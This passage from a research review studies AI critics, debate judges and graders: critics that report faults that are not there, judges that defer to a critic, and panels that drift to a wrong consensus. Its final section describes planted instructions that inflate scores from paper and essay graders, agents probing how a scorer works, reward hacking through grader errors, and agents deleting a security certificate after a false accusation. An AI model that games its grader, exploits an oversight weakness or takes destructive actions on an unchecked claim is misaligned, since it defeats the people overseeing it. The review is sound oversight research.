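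They also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second contractor who read its criticism agreed in 24% of cases that the problem seriously lowered the answer's rating. Second contractors who saw no criticism rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The criticism may have swayed some of the contractors who read it, but the result suggests that many supposedly flawless answers had real faults. That makes it hard to measure how often a critic invents faults.

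### Correct programs that reviewers reject

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, short Python programs and asked whether each met its written requirement. One prompt asked only for a verdict. A fuller prompt also asked the model to explain why and fix the code if the answer was no. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct programs with the first prompt and 73% with the second.

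Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 of the models' reasons for rejecting correct programs. In 48%, the model broadly claimed that the logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which the program would fail. Another 14% relied on requirements that the task did not state, 13% on supposed errors at boundary values and 12% on a misreading of the requirement.

In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) repeated the experiment in November with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, and checked whether the programs labelled correct actually were.

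| Reviewers | Basis for calling a program correct | Rejected, verdict only | Rejected, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five | Original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's six | Original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag's six | Stronger tests, Java programs added | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag's six | Same, after checking disputed programs | 3.7% | 5.9% |

Many of the apparently invented faults were real. With the fuller prompt, at least one model rejected 135 programs that had passed the stronger tests. Farrag found that 77 of these were defective and 29 had ambiguous requirements, and found no defect in another 23. Some of the defects were obscure, such as an overflow with very large numbers. Farrag looked for defects mainly in rejected programs, so the last row may slightly understate the rate of false alarms.

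The fuller prompt still raised that rate, and it mostly made the models stricter. They accepted 1.0% of buggy programs with the short prompt and 0.8% with the fuller one. Combined with the last row of the table, these rates give a discriminability (d′) of about 4 for both prompts, while the criterion (c) rises from 0.27 to 0.42. More capable models were less affected. With the fuller prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of the programs that passed the stronger tests, while Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6%.

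Models also invent faults when the question is neutral. In *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), twelve models reviewed 114 pairs of hardware designs written in Verilog. Each pair had a correct and a buggy version, and the models saw one version at a time and had to call it correct or buggy. Together they rejected correct designs 325 times and missed bugs 59 times. When they rejected correct designs, they misapplied Verilog's rules, demanded features that the specification didn't mention, or objected to legal constructs.

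The rejection rate for correct designs ranged from 1.8% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 58.8% for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 was much worse at telling correct designs from faulty ones, not just stricter (its d′ was 1.9, compared with 3.9 for Haiku). GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86% when it had to trace the logic before giving a verdict. In a further test on three models, asking for the same tracing after the verdict didn't help. In 15 responses, a model gave a verdict and then argued for the opposite one. Taking a majority vote over five responses from the same model didn't help either, because the five usually agreed.

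AI reviewers of scientific papers seem to do better. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, tested twelve systems on 30 recent papers in astrophysics and machine learning. They planted errors in some copies and checked the systems' objections to the untouched copies. Most systems had a false-positive rate below 10%, and mathematics was the main source of false objections. This rate excludes vague or debatable complaints, because they counted only clear objections.

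### Whether a leading question is to blame

The best way to test the effect of asking for faults would be to give one model the same flawless work twice, once with a neutral question and once with a request to find the faults. No experiment described here does exactly that, but three come close. Farrag used the same models and the same correct programs, but even the fuller prompt asked for a fault only if the model had already answered no.

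In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, Yang (2026) gave six models 123 essay passages and either asked "Does this text have errors?" or told them to find the errors that the text "has". The second wording raised the average number of reported errors by about 0.6 for GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and had no statistically significant effect on the other four models.

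Stating a number of errors had a much larger effect. When Yang raised the stated number by four, the GPT and Claude models reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors, while the two Gemini models' counts barely changed. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o had found only one. When told there were six, it reported the same error and five false ones, four of which were about spaces that weren't there. But every passage contained at least three real errors, so Yang didn't test what happens with flawless text.

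In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) had eight models judge whether pieces of code were safe or vulnerable. Some of the code was safe, and the instructions varied while the code stayed the same. Some instructions were to verify that the code met security standards, and others were to identify threats. Changing the instructions made the models more or less ready to call code vulnerable, which raised or lowered correct detections and false alarms by similar amounts. Models that switched to "vulnerable" often couldn't name the actual vulnerability. This is the best evidence that asking a model to look for faults produces false alarms, but the main comparison is between a reassuring and an alarming instruction, so it doesn't isolate the effect of moving from a neutral question to an alarming one.

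Models outside the overseer role also go along with false presuppositions. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested the small model Minerva-7B on 25 facts, using five wordings to introduce a falsehood. The model failed to correct the falsehood 18 times when the prompt presupposed it, but one to four times with the other wordings.

Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, found a related weakness in agents. The agents were shown correct work and a message that falsely blamed it for a later problem. In one task, the message blamed a website's security certificate, and the agent removed the certificate even though it recognised that this would disable secure connections. Across 14 models, such accusations led agents to damage correct work in up to 60% of runs. The agents could not disprove the accusation themselves, but they could have left the work alone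 and asked for evidence.

Invented faults seem to come mostly from weaknesses that models also have outside the critic's role. Models make factual errors about code even when the question is neutral, and they tend to accept the assumptions in a question or an accusation. The critic's role matters because a critic is always asked a leading question, even when the work is sound. Whether the role has any other effect is unknown, because even the neutral prompts in these experiments asked the model to act as a reviewer.

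### Checking that a reported fault exists

Training can also reward a critic for inventing faults. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to list the faults in a mathematical proof and then score it 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, its reward depended on how close the score came to an expert's:

reward = 1 − |model's score − expert's score|

Suppose an expert scores a proof 0 because it divides by a quantity that could be zero. A model that also scores the proof 0, but blames a different, sound step, gets the full reward of 1. If the proof were flawless, a model that invented a serious fault and gave the proof 0 would earn nothing. The reward therefore discourages inventing faults in flawless proofs but not in flawed ones.

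To fix this, Shao and colleagues had experts rate the model's analyses on whether the reported faults existed and justified the score. They trained a second model, the *meta-verifier*, to give similar ratings, and multiplied the first model's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. In the example, the analysis that reports a fault in a sound step would receive little reward. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier gave these ratings, and the first model had been trained to get high ratings from it, so the true improvement may be smaller.

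A second check is promising because it is easier to examine one specific claim than to search a whole proof for errors. Saunders and colleagues applied the same principle when they asked whether a criticism was valid. *CAPE* (2025) reports that its graders invented issues 19% of the time without a second check and 4% with one. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) applies the idea to faults in images. The checker can still make mistakes. Cai and colleagues' judges accepted more wrong answers when these came with an explanation, and a good argument for an imaginary fault might persuade a second model in the same way.

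Some systems repeat checks to catch more real faults, but this can also increase false alarms. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) trains its proof checker with a meta-verifier and accepts a proof only if it passes eight separate checks. If each check had an independent 5% chance of reporting a fault in a correct proof, the system would reject 34% of correct proofs. The real figure would be lower if the checks tend to make the same mistakes, as Mahmud's reviewers did.

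Checking work in smaller steps may reduce both missed faults and false reports of faults. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), simpler checkers, including GPT-5.4 reading the whole proof, accepted some invalid proofs and rejected valid ones over gaps that didn't exist. A system that verified each step strictly found the fatal flaw in all 10 invalid proofs and passed 8 of the 11 valid ones. It stopped at the other three because they left ambiguous conventions unstated.

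With code, a program can do the second check. Jin and Chen proposed a filter that runs both the submitted program and the critic's fix. It overturns the rejection if the two behave identically, or if the fix fails where the original works. In Farrag's test, the filter overturned 62 of 195 rejections of supposedly correct Python programs. After Farrag excluded the programs that turned out to be defective, it overturned 30 of the remaining 58 rejections. It also raised the share of buggy programs accepted from 0.8% to 1.2%.

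A critic that can run code itself may still not use it to check the faults it reports. Farrag also tested a coding agent based on GPT-6.2 Astra, which ran commands in 171 of its 300 reviews. In 168 of those, it replaced the submitted program with its own fix and ran only the fix, without checking whether the fault it had reported was real.

### What false alarms cost

Invented faults do more harm when real ones are rare. At Farrag's corrected rates for the fuller prompt, a reviewer checking 100 programs, 10 of them buggy, would make about 10 correct rejections and 5 false ones. If only one program in 100 were buggy, it would make about 6 false rejections for every correct one. A developer who investigates six imaginary bugs for each real one will probably start to skim the reports, and may then miss the real one. Mahmud warns that engineers will eventually ignore such a reviewer, though none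 of these studies measured whether they do.

A developer who trusts the critic can also make the code worse. Among the programs that Farrag still considered correct after the final check, 29% of the proposed fixes failed the tests or didn't run. An invented fault could similarly mislead a model that judges the work after reading the critique.

The fuller reports also have benefits. When Farrag's models correctly rejected a buggy program, 93% of their fixes passed the tests, and other models judged that nearly all the explanations identified the planted bug. A developer can use such a report to reproduce the fault before changing anything. If an automated system uses only the verdict, the shorter prompt is the better choice on Farrag's results, because it caught almost as many bugs and raised fewer false alarms.

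## Judges that hear a debate

A developer can also pass a critic's objections to a judge, so that the judge hears two accounts of the same work. To test whether the second account helps, researchers usually compare this setup with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for one answer and nobody contradicts it. In the standard version, the consultant has to argue for the right answer half the time and a wrong one the other half, and the judge doesn't know which.

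Consultancy is a fairly direct test of anchoring on claims, because a judge that always believed the consultant would be right exactly half of the time. The judge's accuracy also reveals how far it distinguishes between consultants that are right and consultants that are wrong:

share of right consultants believed − share of wrong consultants believed = 2 × accuracy − 1

A judge with 60% accuracy, for example, believes right consultants 20 percentage points more often than wrong ones.

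Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed debate as a remedy in 2018. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that a debater who makes a false claim risks being exposed by an equally capable opponent, so the honest debater should win as long as lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues intended debate for training models, but the experiments described here use it only to judge answers.

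### Early experiments and the hidden text

Michael and colleagues tested debate with human judges, who answered questions about science-fiction stories they had not read. The debaters and consultants had the full story and could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. When skilled human debaters argued, judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. When GPT-4 argued, debate had no advantage (78% against 80% for consultancy).

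One reason is that GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers, which is mainly why consultancy looked safe. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, and only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Dishonest human consultants, by comparison, deceived the judges 40% of the time.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of stories but had stronger models argue. It also compared human judges with language model judges.

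| Judges | Accuracy with no help | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The model judges' 54% accuracy means they believed consultants arguing for the right answer only about 8 percentage points more often than those arguing for the wrong one, compared with about 56 points for human judges. Khan and colleagues then made the arguments more persuasive, mostly by generating several versions and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. The judge became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were.

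The judges couldn't check anything for themselves, so these results don't show that debate stops a judge from trusting too much. The opponent may have helped mainly by quoting a passage that the other side had left out. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that, without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine tasks. In some, only the debaters could read the source text, and in the others the judge saw everything they saw. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on both kinds of task, but consultancy is an easy baseline to beat when the consultant can be made to lie. It is harder to beat the same judge answering without help. When the text was hidden, debate did so for all but the weakest judge, though letting the judge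 read the text worked better still. When nothing was hidden, debate gave little or no benefit. GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with a debate, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear difference, and Gemini Pro 1.5, judging debates between copies of itself, did worse.

Kenton and colleagues also studied cases where the model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. This is closer to ordinary oversight, where the system under review is usually trying to be right. The consultant chose correctly on 71% to 88% of the questions, depending on the type of task, and it convinced the judge about equally often whether it was right or wrong. Question difficulty may explain some of this, since questions that a strong model gets wrong are often hard for a weaker judge too. When an opponent argued back, the judge rejected many more of the wrong answers but also somewhat more of the right ones, so part of the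 benefit came from the judge being stricter overall.

### A critic that is better than the judge

Two years later, in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps a judge that can see everything. A proposer solves a problem and argues for its solution. The same model, acting as a critic, decides whether it agrees and explains why. Both then speak again, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy condition, the proposer argues alone. Because the model never has to defend an answer it would not have chosen, consultancy is a stronger baseline here than in the early experiments.

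The problems were 976 programming-contest tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages the F1 score for right solutions and the F1 score for wrong ones, so that a judge couldn't do well by accepting everything. If 70% of the solutions were right, such a judge would be 70% accurate, but its F1 scores would be 0.82 and 0, which average to 0.41.

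The table shows the gain in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate, in percentage points. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Solved unaided (debater, judge) | Gain from debate | Checked in consultancy | Checked in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
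| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. With a simpler judging prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, because the judge did better in consultancy. The 7.3-point gain was still statistically significant.

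In the three successful pairings, debate lowered the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. The share of right solutions it rejected stayed about the same, so these judges became better at telling right solutions from wrong ones, not just stricter. Opus 4.5, by contrast, tended to reject right solutions when shown only the solution, and the most common change in its verdicts after a debate was from rejecting a right solution to accepting it.

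Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to help. The first is that the critic must be better at classifying solutions as right or wrong than the judge is when it sees only the solution. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was slightly worse than the judge for the gpt-oss pair and 0.7 points better for the smaller Qwen pair. The debaters were better than the judge at solving the problems in all five pairings, so that advantage alone isn't enough.

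The second condition is that the judge must check the critic's statement rather than treat it as testimony to summarise. Suppose the critic says that a program fails when its input is an empty list. A judge that checks this claim will trace the program on an empty list, while a judge that treats it as testimony will note that the two speakers disagree and then decide whom to believe.

The two unsuccessful judges checked much less once a critic had spoken. Elasky and colleagues reviewed samples of correct verdicts and recorded whether the judge had worked through the problem itself. The rate fell from 82% to 31% for gpt-oss-20B and from 67% to 53% for Qwen3-4B. When the judges saw only the opening statements, it fell from 67% to 16% and from 61% to 25%, respectively. Since the judge and the problems stayed the same, the change came from the circumstances of oversight. Yet it barely affected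 the judges' scores. Perhaps the critic's statement made up for the lost checking, or the checking had not helped much.

The experiment can't show whether both conditions are necessary, because each of the five pairings met either both or neither. A judge that copied a better critic without checking anything would also improve. In the unsuccessful pairings, the critic had almost nothing to add by Elasky and colleagues' own first measure, although they write that the judges failed to use the critic's signal. A more informative test would pair a much better critic with a judge that rarely checks.

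The sample is also small. Elasky and colleagues describe their rule as a hypothesis that fits five pairings. The three pairings that succeeded were also the three most capable. The reviews of programming verdicts covered only about 20 transcripts for each combination of verdict and correct answer.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the successful pairings, cutting the later speeches left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. A developer could get nearly all of the benefit from one answer, one independent critique and one verdict. On the programming tasks, replacing the critic with a second consultant did not close the gap with debate, so the benefit didn't come only from having more text to read. The critics made few of the false accusations that other critics are prone to. When they erred, they mostly approved wrong solutions.

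### People and models as judges

The judges in Elasky and colleagues' experiment were all models. In October, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared models with people as judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known developments in science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair. Before and after each debate, the judges chose the statement they thought was true.

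| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The gains for people and GPT-5.2 were statistically significant, as was the loss for Gemma. Consultancy did not help people, whose accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

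The paper's title overstates the contrast. Most of the models already knew the answers, so they had little room to improve. The people began below chance, partly because Carro and colleagues made sure that about half of them held a false belief about the general topic. All the models except Gemma still finished well above the people. The human result is uncertain, because each group had fewer than a hundred members and the debate group started 10 points lower than the consultancy group. Another group of people also became more accurate after reading debates, from 52.0% to 63.0%, but the gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

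For a fairer comparison, Carro and colleagues told models to hold a true or a false general belief, which brought their starting accuracy down to about 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash barely changed. But they told the judge both to answer from an assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons. A judge that didn't change its answer may just have been following the first instruction.

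The drops in accuracy are more relevant to whether judging makes a model more vulnerable. Before the debate, Gemma chose the true statement 72% of the time. After reading equally long arguments for both sides, it did no better than chance. Claude Sonnet 4 lost 6 points after debate and 8 after consultancy, though only the second loss was statistically significant. Cai and colleagues also found that persuasive explanations misled judges about questions they could answer. An opposing argument evidently doesn't always prevent this.

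An earlier study had more encouraging results with models. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 and had them judge factual claims about the disease, with GPT-4o doing the arguing. People's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. As judges, GPT-4o and the small Qwen2.5-7B did about as well as people after a debate, at 69.8% and 70.7%. Qwen's accuracy was 19 points higher after debate than after consultancy.

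GPT-4o judges that also received a description of one of the human participants reached 78.5%, so the judging prompt mattered at least as much as whether the judge was a person or a model.

Rahman and colleagues' debaters could cite reference sources on each claim, which may explain why their model judges benefited more from debate. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to correct a belief. This would also explain the large gains with hidden stories. Debate may also help only when the gap in ability between judge and debaters is neither too small nor too large. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters to need their help, and Gemma too weak to assess their arguments. Carro and colleagues did not vary the gap directly, so they treat this explanation as tentative.

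### How far people share the anchoring

People also believe a lone adviser too readily. Rahman and colleagues' counts imply that people sided with the consultant 84% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong, a discriminability (d′) of 0.67 and a criterion (c) of −0.66. Cai and colleagues' model judges did about as badly when they read plain justifications, although the two tasks have little in common. When people started with the right answer and a consultant argued against it, half switched to the wrong one.

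Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied this anchoring in a more ordinary situation. They accurately told people that a model was right most of the time but not always (its answers were right 75% of the time). In their first study, 192 people estimated how probable each answer was to questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, then talked to the model and estimated again. The average probability they gave the model's answer rose from 0.53 to 0.81.

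Much of that rise was reasonable. Someone who knows nothing about a question should trust a source that is right three times out of four, and 0.81 is only a little too high. People also moved less towards the model's answer when it was wrong. But after talking to the model they were right 71% of the time, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer.

Some judges had read the model's arguments for both possible answers before the conversation, much like a short debate. These judges moved less towards the model's preferred answer than the others and were more accurate on questions the model got wrong, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Kenton and colleagues had found a similar pattern with model judges, which benefited from hearing an opponent mainly when the model under review was wrong.

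The second study is stronger evidence of bias because people could check the answers. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. The freelancers saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then researched each question online for about 20 minutes. Afterward they were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. This was also true of the freelancers who were offered a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

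Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became more confident in the whole answer whenever they confirmed any part of it. One answer contained a word-by-word translation of a Lojban sentence. A freelancer who looked up a few of the words and found them correct might trust the conclusion more, even though the error in another such answer could be in the one word they skipped. A long agent record also contains many harmless details that a monitor can confirm.

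GPT-4 wrote a list of research questions to help people check its answer, but the list made no overall difference to their accuracy. People were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it. Ten others who looked for the answers with no help from a model also averaged 73%. This group was small, but there was no sign that seeing the model's answer made people more accurate than searching on their own.

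These experiments suggest that anchoring affects people as well as language models. They don't show whether overseeing makes it worse in either, because everyone in them was evaluating an answer. But they do undermine the assumption that a person who reviews a model's verdict will correct its bias, since seeing the verdict first may bias the reviewer too.

### Judges that discuss a case with each other

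A developer might instead use several judges and let them talk to each other. Discussion can correct one judge's mistake, but it can also spread that mistake to the others.

Panels of models can be useful even without discussion. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* that such panels improved judging by up to 15%. However, they measured whether a judge's preferences were consistent with each other, not whether they were correct, so a panel whose members all make the same mistake would score well.

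Carro and colleagues tested panels that did discuss their cases. In most of them, every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4. The prompts gave some judges a true general belief and the others a false one, so that the majority was right in half of the panels. After reading a debate and giving a verdict, the judges exchanged arguments over three rounds and decided again.

Judges tended to join the majority. In panels of three that didn't have to agree, 25.1% of judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 8.2% of those in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%.

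Forced consensus also made the panels less accurate. When two of the three judges had received the true belief, the panel was right 92.6% of the time before the discussion and 81.9% afterwards. The overall averages imply that when two judges had received the false belief, accuracy rose only from about 5% to about 6%. A single judge with the false belief therefore lowered a panel's accuracy much more than a single judge with the true belief raised it.

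In panels of three without forced consensus, 25.8% of outnumbered judges who were right abandoned their answer, while 17.7% of those who were wrong corrected theirs. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. Low confidence doesn't explain the difference, because judges with the true belief were more confident on average. Carro and colleagues suggest that the wrong positions may have been more persuasive, or that judges committed more strongly to a false belief than to a true one. The prompts gave the judges these beliefs, so mistakes that judges make on their own might spread less easily.

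Panels of different models with different personas did better. Outnumbered judges who were wrong corrected themselves more often than outnumbered judges who were right gave in (27.8% against 11.1% in panels of seven). Discussion raised the accuracy of these panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. The models and the personas changed together, so either could be responsible. Among panels of identical judges, voting without discussion was safer than forced consensus, although it didn't significantly improve on the judges' first answers. Going from three judges to seven didn't help significantly either.

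Human judges who read a debate were about as accurate before discussing it with each other (63.0%) as they were afterwards (62.2%). A developer who wants several opinions, whether from people or from copies of one model, should therefore collect the verdicts before the judges see each other's answers.

### Whether the judge now defers to the critic

Debate can make a judge defer less to the system under review, but the judge may defer to the critic instead. In Elasky and colleagues' three successful pairings, the judge's score came within 3 points of the critic's, which would also happen if the judge copied the critic. The judges rarely changed their verdicts after hearing the proposer's reply.

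The transcripts suggest that these judges did more than copy, since they did their own working in 91% to 100% of the correct verdicts reviewed after a full debate. But deference matters most when the critic is wrong, and the published rates of checking don't cover verdicts in which a wrong critic misled the judge. Checking dropped for the two unsuccessful judges, which makes it more likely that they simply shifted some of their trust to another speaker.

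Deferring to a critic can still improve a judge's decisions if the critic is right more often than the judge. But the critic may miss the same mistakes as the proposer. Elasky and colleagues' critics were the same models as the proposers, and they mostly erred by approving wrong solutions. A judge that defers to such a critic will accept the mistakes that the critic and proposer both miss, and the critic's approval will seem to justify confidence in the answer.

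An experimenter could measure this deference by planting false critiques. The judge would see correct programs, each with a specific but false objection, such as an input on which the program supposedly fails. It would also see the same programs with no critique, and faulty programs with true objections. If the false objections led it to reject correct programs almost as often as the true ones led it to reject faulty programs, the judge would be deferring to the critic. Elasky and colleagues advise developers to test, before relying on debate, whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks what the critic says. Planted critiques would test the second point directly instead of inferring it from what the judge writes.

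## Graders whose verdicts the graded model is trained to win

In the debate experiments, the judges' verdicts did not change the models that argued before them, but a grader's scores in training shape the model that writes the next answers. This suggests that overseers might also do worse than other models because their inputs come from an adversary. Most people who ask a chatbot a question want a good answer, whereas a system under review gains from a good verdict even if its work is bad.

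"Adversary" can mean several things here. An outsider may plant instructions in a document the overseer reads. The reviewed system may try to influence its own score. Training may favour whatever the grader accepts, even if nobody intends to mislead it.

### Text planted by outsiders

Planted instructions are a risk for any model that reads outside material. NIST, the US standards agency, describes them as a growing risk for agents that process emails, websites and code repositories. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), attacks hidden in outside content succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.77% of the time on average, compared with about 0.05% for direct attacks in chat. The two kinds of attack may have differed in other ways, but the model was working as an ordinary agent, so the weakness isn't limited to overseers.

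Overseers are vulnerable too. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had twelve models review 898 conference papers with and without a planted instruction that favoured the paper. The table gives their results for the NeurIPS 2022 papers that each model had originally scored below 8 out of 10.

| Reviewer | Score rose | Score reached 8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 96.4% | 94.1% |
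| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.0% | 0.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.0% | 0.0% |

The lowest figures may be mostly noise, since some scores would rise on a second reading anyway. The effect also varied with the papers, as GPT-4o mini raised its score for only 26% of the low-scoring papers from another conference, ICLR 2025.

*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports that text planted in school essays raised their scores by an average of 6.43 points on a 27-point scale. The grader had a simple prompt with no protection against such text.

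Neither study tested its models in another role, so it is unclear whether judging makes them more susceptible to manipulation. Judging probably exposes them to more attempts, because people whose papers or essays are being judged have an obvious reason to plant text that sways the judge.

### Systems with a stake in the verdict

The system under review may also try to raise its own score. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the outside AI evaluator METR, found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. A system that studies its grader can look for that grader's particular errors, so the grader's error rate on a fixed set of answers may greatly understate the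 risk.

But a grader's errors can matter even when nothing studies the grader. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a program for automatically improving prompts raised a judge's scores with changes that added nothing to the content. It did this by keeping the changes that scored well, without breaking any rules or using any tools.

### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose a grader wrongly accepts 5% of bad answers. If a model makes 20 bad attempts and the grader's errors are independent, the chance that the grader accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. For an error rate f and n bad attempts, the chance is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. The grader's accuracy on each answer hasn't changed, but a developer who keeps whatever it accepts will often keep a bad answer.

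Selection is most harmful on hard problems, where few of the model's answers are right. Suppose the same grader accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If 50 of a model's 100 answers are right, the grader accepts those 50 and, on average, 2.5 wrong ones, so about 5% of the accepted answers are wrong. If only one of the 100 is right, it accepts that one and about five wrong ones, so about 83% are wrong.

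*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern when people rechecked mathematical solutions that an automatic checker had accepted. They judged 28% of the solutions wrong when the model had needed up to two attempts, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. A language model judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked only 6.7%, 9.5% and 12.6% wrong in the same three groups.

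The 64% figure depends on the errors being independent. The next table shows three graders that each accept 5% of bad answers on average but distribute their errors differently.

| How the grader errs | Chance of accepting at least one of 20 bad answers to a question |
|---|---|
| Each bad answer has a 5% chance of acceptance | 64% |
| On one question in ten, each bad answer has a 50% chance; on the rest, none | 10% |
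| It accepts every bad answer to one question in twenty, and no others | 5% |

When errors cluster on certain questions, extra attempts at the same question add less risk. Clustering also makes repeated attempts less likely to include a right answer. Iyengar (2026) reports in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that Llama 3 8B solved an average mathematics problem on 27% of attempts. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer 96% of the time, but the measured figure was 61%. The model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems, so nearly any answer a grader accepts on those problems will be wrong.

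Asking more judges also helps less when they repeat the same errors. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight judges. If the judges had made independent errors at the same average rate, the share would have been about 15%. A majority vote over nine calls to these judges accepted slightly more wrong answers than a single call did (53.4% against 50.7%). On GPQA's science questions, however, the nine-call vote reduced wrong acceptances by a quarter.

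### Errors that training can spread

Selection can exploit a grader's errors much more when they depend on a feature of the answer than when they depend on the question. Suppose a grader catches every bad answer except those with one flaw, and 5% of a model's bad answers have that flaw. Training rewards those answers and discourages the other bad ones. If the flaw spreads to half of the model's bad answers, the grader will accept 50% of them, even though the grader itself hasn't changed. Its weakness may be ordinary, such as giving too much credit to a plausible explanation.

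In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this by adding errors to a perfect grader of arithmetic problems. Random errors mostly delayed learning. When the grader systematically accepted wrong answers, learning could stop early or reverse, and in one case the grader was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about the fiftieth training step. The initial error rate was a poor predictor of the outcome, since learning could collapse even when that rate was very low.

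Gupta and Joshi's *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of 58 studies, reaches a similar conclusion. In one experiment it describes, flipping the rewards on 40% of questions at random lowered a model's final accuracy only from 75.9% to 72.0%. In contrast, one of Egashira and colleagues' systematic errors reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. But random errors aren't always harmless, as another model in the first experiment collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were flipped.

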